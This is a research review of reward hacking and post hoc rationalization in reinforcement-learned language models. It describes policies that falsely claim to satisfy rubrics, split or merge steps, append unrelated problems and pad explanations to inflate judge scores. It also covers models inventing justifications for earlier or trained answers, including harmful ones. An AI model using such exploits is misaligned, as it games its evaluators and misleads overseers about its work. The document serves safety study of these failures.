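After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of responses from the policy first trained by imitation, compared with 1.7% from the other policy. The search looked for references to the rubric and for statements about the response's own correctness, structure or length. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the imitation-trained policy said that it had presented each part, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric. The judge gave this response a perfect score, while a response from the other policy that contained actual formulas scored 0.648.

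Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses and told it not to give credit for such claims alone. The imitation-trained policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other policy's barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889.

Training can reinforce such commentary only if a policy tries it often enough, and this comparison is relevant to that condition. Both policies faced the same kind of reward, but only one learned to exploit it on a large scale. That policy had imitated responses written to satisfy a rubric, so it may have produced more such commentary from the start. The policies' preparation also differed in other ways, so the experiment does not establish the cause.

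A judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will resist exploitation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied verifiers, models that compare a policy's final answer with the correct one. On a set of difficult cases, fine-tuning a small verifier raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49% to 62% and reduced the share of its acceptances that were wrong. Yet the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier averaged 55.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained with the original. Huang and colleagues found that some fine-tuned verifiers were easier for a policy to fool, even though they were more accurate on fixed examples.

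Sometimes a judge simply misses an error. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on judges' verdicts left its accuracy flat, while training it on the correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points.

### Splitting and merging steps

Rahman and colleagues also used their process reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. These models read the complete solution before writing a verdict on step 1, so their verdicts are hindsight scores. Rahman and colleagues tried several formulas for turning the verdicts into rewards, and the policy found different exploits for different formulas.

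One formula combined the fraction of correct steps with a final verdict on the solution, which was 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × final verdict

Suppose a solution has four steps, one of them wrong. The first part of the reward is 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the policy splits the three correct steps into nine trivial ones, the fraction of correct steps becomes 9/10 and this part of the reward rises to 0.36, even though the mathematics hasn't changed.

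The policy learned to exploit step scores. One problem asked for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. After 80 steps of training, the policy's solution had 19 steps. After 270 training steps, it had 39, including separate steps to note that each number was written in base *b*. Both solutions gave the correct answer, 70. The formula used to train this policy produced the lowest accuracy of those that Rahman and colleagues compared.

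Dividing by the number of steps removed the gain from the poorly rated defense in the earlier example, but a policy can still raise its reward by adding steps that score above the solution's average.

A second formula had the opposite effect. In a solution with K steps, each correct step earned 1/K and each incorrect one earned −1/K. Each token then received the normalized reward-to-go. If a solution has four steps and all are correct, each step earns 0.25, so before normalization the tokens in the first step get 1 and those in the last get 0.25. If the policy writes the same solution as one step, every token gets 1.

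Policies trained with this formula collapsed each solution into a single step. The reward model still tried to divide the text into parts, but it usually judged the first part correct, so the policy kept receiving positive advantages.

Both exploits changed the number and boundaries of the scored steps. Neither depended on a later passage raising the reward model's score for an earlier one.

A third exploit did use later text. In these runs the reward was only the final verdict, and Rahman and colleagues had not yet restricted the response format. The policy attempted the assigned problem and then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve. One assigned problem, about a walk to a coffee shop, had the answer 204. The policy answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and received a reward of 1.0 because the reward model evaluated the matrix problem instead.

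Rewards from the two reward models that checked individual steps reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on mathematics tests fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues prevented this by giving no reward to responses that contained more than one answer or continued after the answer.

During training, the policy quickly learned to raise the reward for an attempt that had already failed by appending a problem. The appended problem gave the reward model something else to grade, but the policy did not defend any step of the failed attempt.

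### Padding an explanation

In most experiments, a reward could rise because the policy is doing better work or because it is exploiting the scoring more effectively. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can calculate the true quality of every response. The policy sees a rule-based decision to allow or block an agent's tool call, and explains it. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. Since there are only 124,416 possible cases, the program can work out exactly which features were responsible for each decision.

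The true score combines *precision*, the share of cited features that mattered, and *recall*, how much of a complete reason the explanation included. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on this score and on seven kinds of imperfect score, while the program recorded the true score of every response.

One imperfect score, called *sufficiency*, measured only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize irrelevant features, so citing nearly everything was a safe strategy. One explanation cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its sufficiency score was 1.00, but its precision was 3/8 and its true score was 0.55.

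Before this training, the policy's average true score on new cases was 0.731. The table shows the results after 150 training steps, with separate numbers where there were two runs:

| Training reward | True score | Features cited, early to late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, and 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667 and 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, and 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
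| Correct decision stated | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

In the first sufficiency run, the sufficiency score reached 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell to 0.667. The explanations did not get longer, so a limit on length would not have caught the exploit. Rewarding only a correct statement of the decision failed because nearly every response earned full marks, which left the policy nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps.

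The language-model judge did no measurable harm, but this was a single run, and the judge only listed the features that each explanation cited. A program calculated the score from that list, so sounding convincing could raise an explanation's score only by changing the list.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment with a second implementation. The final true score was below that of the exact-score policy in all ten runs, clearly in seven. But the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, much less than the average of 0.218 in the original runs, and they could not explain the difference.

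Here, too, the policy exploited the score by changing the scored text itself. The prompt supplied the decision, so the policy had no earlier step of its own to defend. But the result suggests that if a judge credits good reasons and ignores irrelevant ones, a policy defending an earlier step could have an incentive to list as many reasons as it can.

### Correct sentences that add nothing

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with rewards for individual sentences. The policies answered questions about a supplied passage, and a process reward model checked whether the passage supported each sentence of the reasoning. If the final answer was correct, each sentence earned 1 if it was supported and −1 if it wasn't. The policies learned to write sentences that were correct but contributed nothing to the answer.

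The researchers responded by comparing each sentence with the ones before it. A supported sentence earns a reward of 1, but it loses 0.2 if it nearly repeats an earlier sentence. The deduction grows by 0.2 with each further repetition of that sentence, so the fifth repetition earns 0.

Removing this deduction lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy from 62.28 to 61.12 and the share of its answers supported by the passage from 79.77% to 77.88%. That share rose slightly on one of the five question sets and fell by more than four points on another. These figures measure answer quality, not how many empty sentences the policy wrote.

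This exploit was also in the scored sentence. The reward model compared a sentence with the passage, and the deduction took only earlier sentences into account, so nothing the policy wrote later could raise a sentence's score.

### Has anyone tested the incentive directly?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have directly tested whether training a policy on hindsight step scores makes it more likely to defend weak steps later. CriticSearch, *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* and *ScalePRM* all trained policies on scores computed with later steps in view, but none measured how often the policy defended its earlier steps.

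The known exploits each have some of the features that a direct test would combine:

| Exploit | Could the scorer read later text? | Did the policy add commentary on its own response? | Did the reward use separate step scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended refusals (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claims of meeting a rubric (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Appended problems (Rahman and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
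| Split or merged steps (Rahman and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Padded reasons (Arunkumar and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Empty sentences (Nie and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |

The evidence applies most directly to training that rewards every token with the sum of the hindsight scores. Like a reward for the whole response, this sum reinforces later text for anything that raises the total. The defended refusals and the rubric claims show that policies can learn to write persuasive commentary under this kind of incentive.

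This evidence is much less informative about training that gives each step only its own score. In experiments with that kind of training, policies exploit how a step is written or where it begins and ends, and neither requires them to defend the step later. The experiments also don't measure how much a later defense raises an earlier step's score, on average, when a judge scores the steps separately. Without that measurement, the size of the incentive is unknown even when training uses the sum of the step scores.

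These exploits also don't show how often policies defend weak steps when no reward depends on it. This matters because a policy that already defends weak steps can distort their hindsight scores under any credit rule, and research on motivated reasoning after reinforcement learning suggests that training can produce this habit unintentionally.

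## Do reasoning models defend what they have already said or decided?

Most of the evidence on whether models defend themselves when nobody rewards them for it comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers often describe what they find as *post hoc rationalization*, meaning reasoning that supports a conclusion the model had already reached on other grounds. They use the term for three different behaviors:

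| Behavior | What the reasoning supports | Example from the puzzle about powers of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning toward a hidden answer | An answer the model favors internally but has not written | The model already favors the answer 1 and writes steps that lead there |
| Defending a written claim | A claim in the model's own earlier text | The model has written that the cycle is four, and adds that this was the natural place to start |
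| Rationalizing a trained behavior | A tendency that earlier training rewarded | Training rewarded quick guesses, so the model argues that an instruction to check every step doesn't apply here |

Of these three behaviors, only defending a written claim is retroactive justification, because the other two don't involve later text defending an earlier step. Reasoning toward a hidden answer still matters because it produces steps that look better supported than they are. Rationalizing a trained behavior also matters because it could make defenses common before a developer uses hindsight scores.

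### Reasoning toward a hidden answer

If the answer to "Is X south of Y?" is No, the answer to "Is Y south of X?" should be Yes. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of reversed questions like these and kept 4,834 after removing pairs where the same answer could be right for both questions. They collected ten responses to each question from 15 leading models of the time.

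One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In 198 of 200 responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied that the river was south of the salt flat. One of those responses reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. In 126 of 200 responses, the model also denied that the salt flat was south of the river. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

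Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to that type of question had to lean toward Yes or No by at least 5% from an even split. And the version it did worse on had to be the one whose correct answer went against the lean. The rates varied widely:

| Model | Pairs flagged |
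|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The last three models reason at length before answering, and they had the lowest rates in this table. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when its reasoning budget increased from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, because it invented reasons to answer some questions that it had previously declined for lack of information. Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, had a rate of 3.25%. This fits the idea that models pick up the habit from their original training data, before any reward training.

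Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that reversing a question might instead change which facts the model recalls, honestly leading it to a different conclusion. Two observations count against this explanation. Models sometimes kept the same facts for one version of a question and altered them for the other, for example by giving a film a different release date. The researchers could also partly predict the lean from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. Differences in recall could still explain individual cases.

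### Reading and changing the answer in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the hidden answer directly. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict a model's final answer just before it started reasoning. They tested five small models on four kinds of two-choice question. The results for the largest, Gemma 2 9B, show when prediction worked best:

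| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behavior | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe score is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe predicted the answer best on the tasks where reasoning added least. On logical deduction, where the models needed their reasoning most, the other four models had probe scores of only 0.69 to 0.78.

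Being able to predict a model's answer doesn't show that the model has already settled on it, since anyone can predict that a competent student will get an easy sum right. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed the model's internal activity in the direction the probe had found. This often reversed the answer, more often than pushes of equal size in unrelated directions did. The models then wrote reasoning for the new answer. In one case, a model that had reasoned correctly about Lionel Messi now stated that he was a basketball player, which supported the new answer. In other cases, a model stated true facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

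The pushes continued while the model wrote its reasoning, so they may have changed the reasoning rather than an answer fixed beforehand. They also rarely changed the answers of a reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested separately. A hidden answer isn't always final either, since all five models changed more than half of their answers about anachronisms when the researchers replaced their reasoning with a misleading version.

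Other experiments measure how long an early preference lasts. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compares a model's immediate answers with those it gives after full reasoning, and finds that the reasoning often reproduces an initial mistake. However, a gap in the model's knowledge could cause the same error both times, even if the first answer had no influence on the second. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracks which option a model that reads images favors as its reasoning unfolds. In 33.8% of its wrong answers, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint and never moved away from it, while in the rest it settled later.

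A strong early preference may also affect what the model writes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly Mistral-7B favored an answer to a commonsense question before reasoning about it. When the preference was stronger, the model wrote shorter reasoning that focused on explaining one answer and gave fewer reasons against the alternatives. These are correlations, and easy questions may need less discussion. But a judge that reads such reasoning sees a one-sided case, even if it reads only the prefix.

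### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

If a model would give the same answer without its reasoning, the reasoning may be an explanation added for show. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned this idea into a measure called *necessity*. Let p be the probability the model gives its answer after reasoning, and q the probability it gives the same answer without reasoning:

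necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.05, necessity is 0.93, so the answer depends heavily on the reasoning. If both are 0.9, necessity is 0.

To test the measure, Liu and colleagues deliberately trained models to reason badly. One version of OLMo-3-7B-Think was trained to write full solutions to problems whose prompts already contained the correct answer. Other versions learned to write their reasoning in a code, or to replace it with reasoning about an unrelated problem. Two further measures helped to distinguish these kinds of bad reasoning. One checks whether paraphrasing the reasoning changes the answer, and the other checks whether replacing it with irrelevant text of the same length does. Liu and colleagues report that the measures together identified each kind, although the signs appeared at different points in training.

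Low necessity alone doesn't prove rationalization, because a model can honestly explain an answer it could have given immediately, as people do when they explain why 12 is even. Training on correct answers also doesn't guarantee high necessity. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that outcome rewards alone do not ensure that the reasoning produces the answer, or that a reader could reach the same answer from it.

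Recent models also guess openly and look for support afterwards. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied correct answers that models reached by shortcuts, such as guessing a formula from a few cases or checking only that a proposed answer was consistent with the question. The guess about the powers of 7 would be a small example. Such shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to common mathematics problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. They accounted for 21.0% of GPT-5.5's correct answers. These figures are probably too low, because the automatic detector found only about 61% of the shortcuts that human experts confirmed.

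On hard problems, models therefore take many unsupported steps that they could later defend. The categories record how a model found its answer but not whether it defended or disclosed the shortcut. At least one model did disclose it, writing "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a candidate. When Ren and colleagues told a model to avoid shortcuts and allowed it to decline, its accuracy on difficult mathematics problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and it declined 27.3% of the time. Its rate of correct answers without shortcuts fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%.

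### Explanations written with the answer supplied

Developers sometimes create rationalizations on purpose. They have many questions with known answers but few worked solutions, so they show a model both the question and the answer and ask it to write the reasoning in between. They then train other models on the result.

*Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* compares models' explanations of correct answers they are given with reference reasoning, using questions that combine several facts. The explanations often fail to match the reference, even when the model can answer the question unaided. Common faults include missing facts and irrelevant reasoning. Supplying the evidence along with the answer helped substantially on one set of questions and less reliably on another. A model that knows an answer is correct therefore may not be able to explain why, which also bears on a policy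 that defends a lucky guess after the answer is verified.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how far the supplied answer shapes the reasoning, in three ways:

- *Lexical anchoring* measures how many words specific to the answer appear in the reasoning.
- *Trajectory anchoring* measures how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token.
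- *Probabilistic anchoring* measures how much easier the answer is to predict after reading the reasoning.

When the model was told not to reveal the answer until the end, it used the answer's words less often (lower lexical anchoring), but the answer influenced its writing more (higher trajectory anchoring). Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it, much as people who try not to think of something keep thinking of it.

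Asking the model to first outline the type of each step, such as planning or inference, without revealing values lowered all three measures. Models trained on a refined version of this method scored up to 10 points higher than those trained on the reasoning that hid the answer. The failed remedy suggests that telling a policy not to defend its earlier steps could remove the obvious phrases but leave a subtler defense in place. However, Peng and colleagues studied answers supplied to the model, not claims the model had made itself.

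### Defending a claim already written

The early evidence for this behavior comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that the models could not reliably answer in a single step, such as whether a large number is prime. Both models nearly always answered Yes or No first and then explained. GPT-4 got only 16.6% of the questions right, and ChatGPT 39.9%.

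After giving a wrong answer, the models made up false claims to support it. GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no. Across the three sets of questions, GPT-4 recognized 87% of its own false supporting claims when it saw them separately, and ChatGPT recognized 67%. Zhang and colleagues call this *snowballing*, because one mistake leads to others that the model would not otherwise make. They attribute it to training that teaches models to continue a text consistently.

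This is a clear case of retroactive justification, since the model had already written "No" and then gave a false factorization to support it. Unlike the empty praise in the puzzle about powers of 7, the factorization looks like real work. A judge that multiplies 13 by 745 will catch the error, but one that trusts the calculation may give the answer more credit than it would have given a bare "No".

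When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step before answering, errors disappeared on questions about US senators and fell to 10% or less on prime numbers and 30% or less on flight connections. Reasoning first keeps the model from committing to an answer early, but it also lets the model calculate more before it answers, and the experiment does not show how much each of these reduced errors. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors included false claims that it could recognize as false elsewhere.

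### Does a model trust an answer more because it is its own?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how a model's earlier answer affects its later one, without asking for any explanation. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice that supposedly came from another model of known accuracy, and chose again with its first answer either still visible or replaced with "xx".

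Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. If the first answer was visible and the advice contained no recommendation, the model never changed its answer. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it, although it added no new information. When Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from a different model, the effect disappeared, and the model changed its answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden.

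The same model gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to:

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

When the model couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes. In this example, a drop that large would leave the model 37% confident, and it would switch answers. Opposing advice changed the model's answer 85.0% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time when it was visible.

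A model can also adopt an answer it never chose if the answer is presented as its own. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, hinted at an answer to multiple-choice questions in three ways: as an expert's opinion, as a label hidden in the formatting, or as a reply the model had supposedly given earlier. The fake reply was the most effective at making models switch to the hinted answer and argue for it. This may be partly because the prompt with the fake reply asked the model to explain its reasoning, which the model could have interpreted as a request to support that reply.

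The rationalizations were hard to recognize from the text, which is normally all that a judge scoring the steps can see. Among responses that did not mention the hint, a probe of the model's internal activity before the model wrote anything predicted the switch about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading all of the reasoning.

### Judging one's own work

Models also rate their own finished work too favorably. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and computer actions. In one condition, the model rated an item that a user presented in a new conversation. In others, it rated the item after producing it, in the same reply or the next one.

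For code, the researchers could check the ratings against software tests. When the model rated code in a new conversation, its ratings separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on the same scale as the probe scores. The score fell to 0.92 when the model rated its code in its next reply, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. The ratings of faulty code rose more than those of working code. In another test, hidden instructions led a model to write insecure code. The model was up to five times as likely to approve the code when rating it as its own.

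Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling it in a new conversation that it had written the code created little bias, so where the code appeared in the conversation mattered more than who the model was told had written it. This is compatible with the results from Kumaran and colleagues, where attributing a visible answer to another model removed a bias that already existed.

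Both experiments measured choices and ratings, so neither shows how often a model writes a defense that a judge could read. But they suggest a cause of such defenses. If a model becomes more confident in a claim simply because it wrote it, its later remarks about that claim will tend to be favorable. If its confidence rises most for bad work, those remarks will narrow the gap between the hindsight scores of weak and strong steps.

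*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) provides more direct evidence of written defenses. It examines how gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, handles factual questions. In one example, the model first expressed uncertainty and grew more confident as it continued, although its answer was wrong. With more reasoning, wrong answers tended to appear earlier and recur more often, frequently with invented details to support them.

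### How often do models correct themselves instead?

Reasoning models can also go back and fix mistakes, and developers often credit the models' success to this ability. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often models do this. They collected 3,427 attempts at mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, found every point where a model reached a possible answer, and compared each answer with the next one in the same attempt.

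More than 90% of the time, the next answer was the same as the previous one or equally correct. In most cases, changes from a wrong answer to a right one made up less than 2% of the total. The text after the first answer accounted for between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures make self-correction look rarer than it is, because a model whose first answer is right has nothing to correct. If the first answer is right 70% of the time and later reasoning adds 3.5 percentage points, the model has repaired a net 3.5 of every 30 wrong answers, or about 12%. With a gain of 1.4 points, the figure is about 5%. The method also misses errors that a model fixes before its first answer, such as a sign mistake corrected two lines later.

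Not every confirmation is a defense. Kang and colleagues classified the text by whether the answer changed, so solving the problem again by a second method and remarking that the first method was sensible both count as confirmation. A second solution is real work and can deserve credit. Still, when a model repeats a wrong answer, its later text gives a judge more reason to accept the steps that led to that answer.

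Training on solutions with more reflection mainly improved models' first answers rather than their ability to correct them. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions that stopped at either the first or the sixth candidate answer. The longer solutions raised final accuracy by an average of 4.05 percentage points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections.

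Models do better when someone asks them to look for an error. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a small model read step-by-step arithmetic and equation solving, each chain with one inserted mistake, and had to name the first wrong step. It often found that step but sometimes pointed to a later one. The model had not made the mistake itself, which may have helped. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier research in which models corrected errors from outside sources but missed identical errors in their own output.

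Models can overcome their preference for their own answers when the error is obvious. Kumaran and colleagues also asked a model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct reply with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. Models thus seem most likely to stand by a claim when the question is uncertain and nothing contradicts them. Many steps in a written solution fit those conditions better than tool use does, because a failed search or an error message can contradict the model.

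### Rationalizing a trained behavior

Reward training can teach a model to rationalize even if no reward depends on how good its justifications are. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a model toward one behavior and then instructed it to do the opposite.

Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. In one, the reward favored full compliance with harmful requests, drawn from a collection of 300. In the other four, which used everyday choices, they trained one model to prefer a safe option over a risky one, another to prefer the risky option, a third to prefer an immediate benefit over a larger later one, and a fourth to prefer the later benefit.

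In each round of training, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, with its reasoning and answer in separate sections. Another copy of Llama scored responses to the harmful requests from 1 to 10 for compliance. In the other settings, a response earned 1 for recommending the favored option and 0 otherwise. For each prompt, the trainer labeled the highest-scoring response good and the lowest-scoring one bad, then adjusted the model toward the good responses. After ten rounds, the models usually earned close to the maximum reward.

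The test prompt included a *constitution*, a list of principles that opposed the training. For example, a model that had learned to prefer immediate benefits was told to favor long-term ones. As training progressed, the models followed the constitution less often in all five settings, and their reasoning increasingly twisted its principles to fit what they had learned. One model wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism.

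Howe and Carroll call this *motivated reasoning*, in which a model emphasizes reasons for a desired conclusion and plays down reasons against it. They distinguish it from reasoning that misreports how the model reached its answer. A model could report its thinking accurately and still mislead a reader if that thinking was biased.

In the four settings with everyday choices, the prompt asked the model to give the answer it thought was right before working through the principles. The model then had a written claim to defend, so these settings combine a trained tendency with retroactive justification. Howe and Carroll also tried a stricter prompt without this request. With that prompt, the models obeyed the constitution more often, but in most settings their obedience still declined and motivated reasoning still grew, although less smoothly.

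The experiment used one small model, ran each condition once and trained only on examples that conflicted with the later instructions. A developer's real training data would contain far fewer such examples. Howe and Carroll leave open whether a small share of them would produce a correspondingly small amount of rationalization.

### What happens when the rules are part of the training?

In a November 2026 follow-up study, *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger used rules the model had learned instead of instructions in the prompt. They first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow principles that included honesty and avoiding harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. They rewarded the original gpt-oss-20b in the same way for comparison.

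The principles slowed the rise in harmful answers but did not prevent it. After 60 steps of training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of the disguised requests, up from 8%, while the models with principles did so for 60%. By step 120, the rates were about the same.

The reasoning differed much more. The models with principles preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this for 34% of its harmful answers. It often seemed to treat the request as an ordinary optimization problem and offered no justification.

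The comparison suggests that models rationalize most when two things they have learned conflict. Hindsight scores could create such a conflict if a developer taught a policy to show its work and admit its guesses, then used rewards that favor unsupported steps that happen to succeed. By analogy with these results, the policy might keep guessing and learn to explain why each guess was acceptable. Khursheed and colleagues did not test this. The arguments they recorded also came before the harmful answers, so even a prefix score could reflect those arguments.

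### Can judges tell?

Howe and Carroll used two judges of different strength. The stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoned before rating each response from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated reasoning). One researcher rated 50 of the same responses, all from a single setting. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46. The weaker one, Llama 3 8B, is the same size as the trained model. It did much worse, and the researchers disagreed with a large share of its verdicts.

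Howe and Carroll then asked the judges to decide whether a response followed the constitution, a task closer to everyday monitoring. Llama 3 8B judged each response twice, once from the answer alone and once with the reasoning included. Howe and Carroll counted the violations it caught from the answer alone but excused after reading the reasoning. This count rose over training in every setting. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, the count stayed between 0 and 2 out of about 60 responses.

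The count leaves out violations that the judge caught only after reading the reasoning, so it measures persuasion in only one direction and doesn't give the average effect that determines whether training rewards a defense. The result also depends on the gap between judge and policy, and companies often monitor large models with smaller ones to save time and money.

Khursheed and colleagues found a similar problem when they rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks. Teaching a model the principles first reduced the share of its cheating that monitors caught, compared with the original model. In the cases Howe and Carroll counted, by contrast, the small judge detected the violation from the answer alone, and showing it the reasoning made its verdict worse.

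## Can the incentive be removed by changing what the judge sees?

Judges often miss rationalizations, so a developer can try to keep judges from seeing them. A judge that never reads the policy's later commentary cannot reward a step because of it, whichever credit rule the trainer uses. But later text also contains the proofs, search results and error messages that show what a step was worth. Each remedy either loses some of that information or takes extra work to get it another way.

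### Stopping at the step

The simplest remedy is to have the judge score each step from the prefix alone, meaning the text up to and including that step. Nothing the policy writes later can change this score, although the policy can still defend a weak claim within the same step. Prefix scoring also gives up the benefit of hindsight, which raised the success rate by almost five percentage points in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*.

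Prefix scores that estimate the chance of success have another weakness, because much of that chance may come from earlier steps or from an easy problem. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, added such estimates to the outcome reward while training a policy on mathematics problems. The policy learned to begin its solutions with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The line contributed nothing, but a solution that starts this way can still succeed, so the step earned a positive reward. Rewarding the change in the estimate, as RUDDER does, avoids this:

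credit for step t = value of steps 1 to t − value of steps 1 to t − 1

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, apply the idea to agents that search for information over as many as 60 tool calls. After each call, a frozen copy of the initial policy reads the attempt so far, and the trainer records the average log-probability that this copy gives to the tokens of the correct answer. The remaining gap d and the credit for a call are:

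d = 0.1 − average log-probability of the correct answer

credit = log(d before the call / d after the call)

Halving the gap earns a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, whether the gap falls from 4 to 2 or from 2 to 1. The credits in an attempt add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so extra calls that change nothing cannot raise the total.

A remark that an earlier search was wise would barely change the gap. A remark that states the answer could shrink it, but the credit would go to the turn containing the remark, and a wrong guess would normally widen the gap. The unsupported guess about the powers of 7 would still score well, because "four" makes the answer 1 easier to predict. The method measures whether a step helped, not whether the policy had grounds for taking it.

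In their main experiments, Tao and colleagues let some of the future back in. A search often returns only a list of links, and the answer appears when the agent opens one, so they averaged each call's credit with that of the next two calls, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. In one attempt, the agent opened two pages that didn't contain the answer and then a third that did. Applying the formula to that attempt gives:

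| Call | Credit for its own change | Credit with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First call | +1.63 | +0.06 |
| Opens a page without the answer | −1.03 | +0.82 |
| Opens another page without the answer | −1.04 | +2.11 |
| Opens the page with the answer | +6.05 | +6.05 |

The look-ahead credits the two unhelpful pages with what the agent found afterwards and removes nearly all the credit for the first call. The trainer also adds a share of the outcome advantage to the last three calls. This uses hindsight, but praise has little influence on it because the later changes still depend on how predictable the correct answer has become.

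On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents, Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to 35.6% accuracy, compared with 30.0% using GRPO. With the longest look-ahead they tried, accuracy fell to 28.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The method needs a short, known answer, and they leave open whether it would work when the correct output is long or open-ended, such as a change to several files of code.

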